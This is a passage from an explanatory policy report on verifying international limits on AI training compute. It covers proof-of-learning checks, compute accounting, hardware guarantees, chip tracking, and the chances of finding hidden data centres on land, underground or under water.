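A laboratory might invent a training history to match its fingerprints. Inspectors could test the history by repeating the entire run, but this would take as much computing as the original, and small differences between machines would make the results diverge. Shavit instead adapts a method called proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021. The laboratory saves all the model's weights at regular intervals. An inspector picks two consecutive saved versions, starts from the earlier one and repeats only the training between them, using the declared data and settings. The result should be close to the later version.

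This test could reveal that a laboratory had used different data or settings from those it declared. It is not yet secure, because other researchers have constructed false training histories that passed the original version. Treaty inspectors would also face a harder problem than the one the method was designed for, because a laboratory hiding a violation knows the true history and may be willing to use more computing power to construct a false one than it used for the training.

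Two rules would make a false history harder to construct. The first would require the laboratory to file the fingerprint of its plan before training, so that it cannot fit the plan to the recorded weights afterwards. The second would require every run to begin with random weights generated from a declared number, so that the laboratory cannot present one long run as several short ones that each begin where the last ended.

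The first rule is difficult to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The model generates much of its training data during the run, so the laboratory cannot commit to that data in advance. Shavit left this problem open in 2023, and reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training.

The laboratory will not want to hand over its data and weights for these tests. Shavit would run the tests in a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors supply and guard the chips, while the laboratory controls what information leaves, which might be only a yes or a no. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

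The scheme also slows the laboratory down. Chips have to pause to make records, each saved version of a model may fill terabytes of storage, and the tests use computing power. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

### Comparing the total with the limit

If the history is true, inspectors can use it to calculate the number of operations in the run. Without it, they might know only that the laboratory used 1,000 H100s for 20 days. At full speed these chips could have performed 1.7 × 10^24 operations, so the run would have broken the limit if its utilisation was above 58% instead of the declared 40%. The chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a utilisation of 29% would have been enough to reach the limit if the treaty counted 8-bit operations the same as others. Baker and colleagues list estimating a given job's utilisation and power use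 as an unsolved research problem.

The inspectors also have to check that the data centre did no undeclared work. They add up the computation used by the declared jobs and compare the total with what the chips could have done, a method Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. If the jobs seem to have run unnecessarily slowly, or the chips used more power than the jobs required, the operator may have left some jobs undeclared.

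The accounts must be more exact when the limit is lower or the site is larger. In 90 days, a site with 10,000 H100s has 900,000 chip-days available. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 29,000 of them, or 3.2%. At a site with 100,000 chips, it needs only 0.32%. Accounts that left 5% of chip-days unexplained could not rule out such a run at either site, but they could rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would need about 32% of the larger site's chip-days. Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors suit agreements in which a small amount of undeclared computing does not matter. At large sites, MIRI's limit would probably require more precision than such agreements do.

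Inspectors might avoid some of this accounting by making large runs physically difficult. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips. The connections between groups would be fast enough for answering users' text questions but too slow for the groups to train a model together efficiently. Existing network equipment could probably do this with minor changes, and inspectors could verify it with visits and cameras without seeing any code. The slow connections would also obstruct legitimate work with images and video, which needs faster ones. At 40% utilisation, one isolated group of 128 H100s could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about 226 days, so under MIRI's limit the groups would have to be smaller or inspectors would have to check what each one was doing.

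Power measurements might distinguish training from inference (running a trained model). But a violator could defeat a simple test by slowing its training enough to look like inference. Scher and Thiergart propose that an inspector first review the code while measuring the power it uses, and later check only that power use stays close to this baseline.

### What can be built, and how soon

The main schemes differ in which equipment inspectors should trust. Features built into the chips give the most direct view of a computation, but Baker and colleagues expect existing features to be vulnerable to hacking. They cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in such security technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive, since four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices avoid this cost,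 but precise measurements might require millions of them, one per chip.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes two designs. One relies on confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The other adds new hardware to the network to record fingerprints of all its traffic. In both designs, the parties jointly build and guard a neutral data centre that checks the records. The two designs could run side by side, so that a flaw in one would not defeat the other.

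Harack and colleagues would give whistleblowers and interviews a supporting role, because they consider people too unreliable to be an agreement's main safeguard. Baker and colleagues treat each as a layer of verification in its own right, although they think it is unclear how effective either would be. The strength of both methods is that many people might talk. Published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. This advantage will shrink if AI systems take over more of the work.

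Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees combine monitoring with enforcement. In the version that Scher and Thiergart consider most promising in the near term, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone breaks in. The processor could count operations, save copies of the chip's memory or restrict which other chips the AI chip communicates with, and an international authority could update the rules later. Whoever controlled those rules could also disable a rival's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

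The first five estimates below come from Scher and Thiergart, and the last three from Harack and colleagues:

| Measure | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Less than 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Less than 2 years |
| Seals, packaging or cameras that reveal tampering with chips | 1–5 years |
| Secure processor beside the chip | Less than 2 years to design and test, then installation |
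| The same functions built into the chip | 3–5 years |
| Separate verification devices | Perhaps several months of focused work |
| New security features in a meaningful share of all AI chips | Several years |
| A complete system for verifying rules on data-centre computing | Not possible in 2025, possible after five years of serious effort |

The estimate of several months looks optimistic for the most capable devices. Baker and colleagues note that intercepting all the traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign advanced network hardware that is proprietary or packaged together with the chips. Simple power sensors could be ready much sooner. Harack and colleagues also lengthen their list of requirements by assuming, for example, that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that a treaty must cover even secret military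 work.

Some components already exist. Nvidia and other companies have built or announced forms of confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Developers have also released a limited system in which hardware signs a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. None of this shows that the technology would withstand a government determined to cheat.

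In mid-2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that engineers still had to build, or find among existing products, suitable network taps and sensors, tamper-proof server cases, and trusted clusters. They also wanted chip designers to develop open, thoroughly tested security features and adopt them in leading AI chips. Research funding was small, with $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in 2024. According to Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), methods for checking how chips are used still need significant research and development. The estimates in the table count from the start of serious work, so the devices are not necessarily any closer now than when the estimates were published.

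### What a compute threshold misses

Even a perfect count of operations would become less informative as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for the same result halved each year, developers could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 within MIRI's limit after two years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts should regularly revise the threshold. The panel could lower it whenever a model reached a given score on a range of tests with less compute than earlier models had needed.

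Lower compute limits would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to sample more chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold AI capabilities at a fixed level indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what these models can do. If those preparations took too long, states could also limit chip production.

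Developers could also split a forbidden run across sites, for example by having 20 data centres each do 5% of it. Each site's share might look like a small legal job, and inspectors would discover the violation only by comparing records from different sites and owners. Shavit proposes treating all the chips in the world as if they had one owner. This takes many more inspections, so he expects it to work only for the largest runs. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres as training across distant sites improves.

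Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because the chips do inference while the model attempts tasks, just as they do when serving customers. Only the later adjustment of the weights is clearly training. Inspectors who saw only power and network traffic might mistake much of the run for permitted use. A treaty would also have to specify which operations count towards a limit. If a laboratory spent 6 × 10^23 FLOP on adjusting weights and 7 × 10^23 on generating attempts, it would break a limit of 10^24 if both counted, but not if only the weight adjustment did.

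A limit on training compute also leaves inference unrestricted. A developer can give a finished model more time to work on each problem, or run thousands of copies of it at once. Scher and Thiergart expect much of the danger to come from this kind of use and from further training of existing models. They chose to study large training runs partly because these make a simpler example.

### Monitoring research

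MIRI's agreement would restrict research as well as training, because better algorithms and data could otherwise make up for the lack of compute. Scher considers how governments might check such a restriction and lists 28 possible measures, some of which aim to prevent violations rather than detect them. Scher leaves open which research should be illegal.

Limits on chips would do little to stop small experiments. Scher cites Peter Barnett's study of the new techniques behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have created about half of these techniques with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, half the number that MIRI's agreement would allow outside monitored facilities. Larger experiments are easier to find, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. Scher also cites research finding that the benefit of several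 of the most important techniques depends on the scale of training.

Inspectors would therefore have to watch people and organisations as well as machines. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter, but the number could be anywhere from thousands to tens of millions, depending on who is counted. Companies with the relevant expertise would have to declare themselves and might have to register research plans, keep records for inspection and submit results before publishing them. Full-time auditors could work inside these companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

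An AI system could review a company's code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would not see the rest. Scher considers automated checks like this the best way to monitor declared organisations. The checks would have to cover all the relevant code, and the AI would have to resist attempts to deceive it. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the declared compute and methods did not explain. An unexpected improvement would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation, because researchers cannot reliably predict how capable a model will be.

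A violator with only a few hidden chips could use them to develop a better algorithm, but it might then need a large monitored data centre to train a model using that algorithm. Inspectors there could look for methods that were not known when the restriction began. They would not need to find the original experiments, but they would miss a violator with enough hidden chips to train the model as well.

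A government that monitors researchers' code, messages and work devices could easily abuse that access to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Legal penalties might reduce the need for such intrusive monitoring by discouraging most researchers and investors. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

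AI systems that can do research would change what inspectors have to look for. Governments might find it easier to justify closely monitoring AI systems than people, and classifiers could scan everything the systems read and write for signs of forbidden work. But these systems are easy to copy, and running them takes relatively few chips. Once they can do research without human experts, a secret project will need only computing power and a copy of a capable model. Scher therefore considers data centres unknown to inspectors the hardest problem for a restriction on research.

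## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

A state that planned to cheat would leave some of its chips off the register that inspectors use at declared data centres. To find them, monitors can track chips from the factory and work out how many are missing, or search for buildings where the chips might be running.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine both routes for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip.) They sort the measures in eight proposals by purpose and find that the proposals focus mostly on keeping declared sites within the rules and less on finding hidden ones. But they expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail as limits become stricter. If monitors tracked every new chip, they would have to search only for chips that already existed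 when the agreement began.

### Counting chips from the factory

The accounting is a subtraction:

missing chips = chips made − chips located − chips scrapped

The number of chips made is the easiest figure to establish. TSMC makes most advanced chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so memory sales could provide a second count to check against the first. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. If limits fell so low that simpler chips were enough to exceed them, a secret factory for those chips would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

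It is harder to establish where the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counts about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traces 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They reached that last figure by judgment rather than calculation, and treat it as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

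The paper calls the units "chips", but they are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's smuggling report, *Diversion and resale* (2026), implies that by the end of 2025 China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, close to the 1.1 million in the other count. If the 20.2 million were physical chips, many would be slower than an H100, so a million missing chips would provide less computing power than a million H100s.

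A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities, though it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. A government that wanted to cheat could order a well-known company to hand over some of its chips. The bound of a million therefore holds only once owners have shown inspectors the chips they are supposed to have.

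Smuggling gives a rough idea of how many chips can be missing from the records. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, violating American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting contain evidence of nearly 300,000.

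Investigators can follow some of this trade, including quite small purchases, through public records. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to find that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were often part of much larger contracts that passed through companies without the proper credentials. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. At the price the universities paid, that sum would buy about 440 chips. These cases are a tiny part of the trade that Epoch AI estimates.

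An agreement would give monitors better records than these investigators had, because manufacturers and owners would have to report every transfer. But the accounts would need to become more accurate as the number of chips grew. An error of 1% could hide 200,000 H100-equivalents in a stock of 20 million, and two million in a stock of 200 million.

### What a hidden site gives away

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large site needs both a power supply and a way to get rid of the heat. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which is close to the maximum rating of the servers alone. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, use 150 to 200 megawatts, to include networking equipment and allow for newer chips that draw more power each. Koopmanschap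 and Barten round down to about one kilowatt per H100. Their findings for sites of different sizes are:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power at 1 kW each | What is visible from outside | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Good. Hiding it is difficult but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on so small a building | Mostly good, but much worse if the owner hides it |
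| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units. The whole site fits in a 12-metre container | Almost none from imagery or power use |

The sharp drop below 10,000 comes largely from one test. Joshua Clymer wrote a classifier, a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site in his sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Clymer's test also used data centres that nobody was trying to hide.

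A search has to avoid false alarms as well as misses. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of towers beside it would be unusual for a building of that size. But if a country had 100,000 buildings of roughly that size and 3% of them had towers, analysts would have 3,000 candidates and would need other evidence to decide which ones to inspect.

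Epoch AI uses cooling equipment to estimate how much computing power a site contains. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch's analysts identify the type of cooling in satellite images and count the units and their fans. They use a model to estimate the site's power use from these details, then estimate its compute from the power use. The method could help monitors check whether a declared site is larger than its owner claims.

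Electricity records are another clue, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night while most commercial buildings do not. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also run continuously. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts. Monitors would also need the utility's cooperation, and an operator could avoid the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state could secretly power even a site with 100,000 H100s.

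A state could defeat both imagery and power records by putting its chips inside a working smelter, which would account for the building's heat and electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the two methods are independent, since a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. Their argument holds for a careless operator, but not for a state that hides its chips this way.

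More efficient chips will make the search harder. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a new 10-megawatt site in five years would have as much computing power as about 105,000 H100s. Even if monitors could still find every site above 10 megawatts, they could miss clusters up to ten times as powerful as those they could miss today.

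Other sensors mainly help to confirm a suspicion. Seismic instruments can detect vibration from underground cooling equipment that satellites can't image, but someone has to place them near the site, and the operator can dampen the vibration. Intercepting network traffic is even less promising because the chips in a training run communicate mostly with one another over an internal network, which the operator can disconnect from the outside world.

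### Suppliers and staff

Baker and colleagues would add information from the companies that supply data centres. Public statements or private documents from suppliers of chips, transformers, chillers and network switches might show deliveries to an undeclared address. Inspectors could also check the plans of declared data centres for hidden rooms. An implausible explanation of how compute was used can be another warning sign, such as a large AI company's claim that it spent a billion dollars' worth of compute on weather simulations.

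Scientific, economic or military advances that declared compute could not explain might also reveal a hidden project, though often too late to count towards *p*.

Informants could reveal a site that no sensor can find. Scher and Thiergart rate human intelligence, which includes spies, whistleblowers and interviews, as feasible within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to become less useful as sites get smaller, because fewer people work at each one. But a state that spreads 10,000 chips over 100 containers still needs people to move the chips, run the sites and connect them, even though each site is harder to see from above. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and chip tracking to keep working against a project split among many small clusters, but expect imagery and inspections to be less effective.

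### Under water and underground

The sea might seem a good place to hide a data centre, since water removes the heat and blocks the view. Companies have built small underwater data centres. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Orkney, in Scotland, using 240 kilowatts. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan.

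Teague and colleagues ask whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents in underwater capsules. It would need about 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each, which is larger than any that have verifiably operated under water. They would cover between 1.7 and 9 hectares of seabed. Undersea cables already carry far more power than the capsules would need, and cooling would be easier than on land.

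The main obstacle to running a data centre underwater is maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many common repairs, such as unplugging and reseating a network connector, have to be done by hand, and in current designs an operator has to raise the whole capsule to replace a failed part. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but the project would still cost more and take longer than one on land.

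Once the capsules were running, satellites would probably not detect their heat. Teague and colleagues estimate the rise in water temperature by dividing the heat released each second by the heat capacity of the water that flows past:

temperature rise = power / (heat capacity × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

A current of 0.17 metres per second keeps the rise in water temperature to 0.3 °C, assuming 200 megawatts of heat, a heat capacity of 4 million joules per cubic metre per degree, a width of 100 metres and a mixing depth of 10 metres. The sea surface naturally varies by at least that much, and coastal currents are usually faster. In a calm lake with very little current, the rise would be at least 0.7 °C and could reach 2.4 °C in summer, so a data centre would be harder to hide in sheltered water.

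The capsules' transformers would also hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the frequency of the power supply. An underwater microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. A country's territorial sea extends about 22 kilometres from its coast, so a rival would usually have to place the microphone inside it. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same sound, so somebody would probably have to survey the seabed with sonar to confirm what was there.

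The best time to catch such a project is during construction. About 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that a large cluster needs. Commercial ships carry transponders, and radar satellites can help find ships that switch theirs off. Relatively few shipyards can build large pressure vessels. None of this would help if the state laid its cables before the agreement began, though repair ships might still reveal the site.

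Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide chips in a mine or an ordinary industrial building than on the seabed. Lorries could deliver the equipment without attracting attention, and technicians could reach it for repairs. The finished site might be easier to find than one on the seabed, but its construction would be much easier to disguise. Monitors with limited resources would do better to watch warehouses and mines than the sea.

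### The hidden project in Plan A

These studies examine how easily monitors could find a site of a given size. The AI Futures Project has also estimated how much compute a state could keep hidden under its Plan A. *AI 2040* describes the plan in a detailed scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can audit.

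*Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the plan, reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide, and the governments could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The plan's supplement on covert projects considers the same problem from the violator's side. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both China and the United States, which tries to stop the diversion, act competently. With 80% confidence, it estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody discovers the project later.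 The 1.5% left over in the essay is slightly above the supplement's percentage range.

The scenario itself uses a smaller number. It assumes a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. About half of the world's total goes to AI research, so declared research has about 200 times as much compute as the hidden project. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the hidden project would therefore need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

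A window this long would greatly reduce the detection rate needed for deterrence. With Gan's payoffs, deterrence over ten years takes only 0.038 findings a year, or one every 26 years on average. According to the plan, monitors would very likely find a project of this size by 2040, partly because lie detectors and methods of checking what AI systems are doing are expected to improve.

Although 500,000 H100s are a small share of the world's compute, they could perform 10^26 operations in under six days at 40% utilisation. The long window depends on the assumption that a project with little compute makes slow progress in research, even if it can train large models. Some readers of the plan have objected that nothing would stop the hidden project from rediscovering the algorithms that the agreement restricts. The authors reply that algorithms leak to hidden projects but compute does not, so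 they would let declared compute grow and restrict algorithms more tightly.

Critics see a danger in keeping the declared chips, because governments could quickly redirect them all to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. Dismantling most of the world's AI chips would avoid this. But it would also make a hidden stock more valuable, as in Fearon's model of accumulating arms. Even a secret cluster of 100,000 chips might then be decisive.

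The estimate of hidden compute may also be too low. If the 20.2 million chips in the world count are H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling into China is 3.3% of the total, and even its lowest estimate is about 1.4%, the top of Plan A's range for hidden compute. The comparison is inexact because smugglers had to evade only American controls, and many of their customers had no need to hide the chips from their own government or from visitors. Under Plan A, Chinese companies would have to show their chips to auditors. Still, the smuggling happened despite American efforts to prevent it, and the supplement assumes that a state-run effort would do less well. Members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about the supplement's estimates and remain very uncertain about them.

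### From size to detection probability

How large a hidden site monitors need to find depends on the limit. Besides MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, Koopmanschap and Barten list three proposals that would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues set this at 10^25 FLOP, and the other two proposals at 10^27. At 40% utilisation, a hidden cluster of H100s would reach different limits in:

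| Hidden H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

A limit of 10^27 FLOP is the easiest to enforce, because breaking it within a year requires a site that is hard to conceal. A state could break a limit of 10^24 FLOP in under ten months with a single container of chips, which satellites and electricity records are unlikely to reveal. To detect it, monitors would have to rely on chip accounting and informants.

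The response window *w* can be longer than the training run, because a state must first divert the chips and prepare a site. It can also be shorter, if the rival needs months to respond. Suppose that monitors make an average of 0.4 findings a year while a violation is under way. This rate is an assumption for illustration, not an estimate. The formula p = 1 − e^(−mw) then gives:

| Response window | Detection probability | Findings a year needed to reach 32% |
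|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 33% | 0.38 |
| 6 months | 18% | 0.77 |
| 29 days | 3% | 4.8 |

With Gan's payoffs, the deterrence threshold is 32%, so this monitoring would barely deter a violation with a 12-month window and would not deter one with a six-month window. If monitors could find a cluster of 100,000 H100s only during its 29-day run, they would need about 12 times the assumed rate. They therefore need to find it while the state is still collecting the chips or building the site.

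When detection methods work independently, their rates add up. Satellite images might contribute 0.1 findings a year, supply records 0.1 and informants 0.2, for a total of 0.4. If the state moved the chips into a mine and satellites no longer helped, the rate would fall to 0.3 and the probability of detection over 12 months to 26%. Informants alone could restore the rate to 0.4 if 40 people knew the secret and each had a 1% chance a year of revealing it, independently of the others.

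The most direct evidence to replace these assumptions would come from trials. A government could hide clusters of known sizes on its own territory, without telling the searchers where or how many, and record how long they took to find each one. Some clusters should be in mines and factories, since results from unconcealed data centres would overstate the detection rate. The searchers would also have to report every building they suspected, so that false alarms could be counted, because a method that flags thousands of warehouses may find the right one without anybody acting on it.

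Smuggling cases could provide a second source of evidence if investigators recorded when each group of chips disappeared and when the first sign of the disappearance emerged. The evidence Epoch AI cites covers about 45% of its median estimate of smuggling. If the average chip had been in China for 18 months, this would correspond to about 0.4 findings a year. But the 18 months is a guess, and with Epoch AI's highest estimate the rate would be only 0.14. Much of this evidence also shows only that chips have gone missing. A government that learned this about a rival would have reason to search but might not know where.
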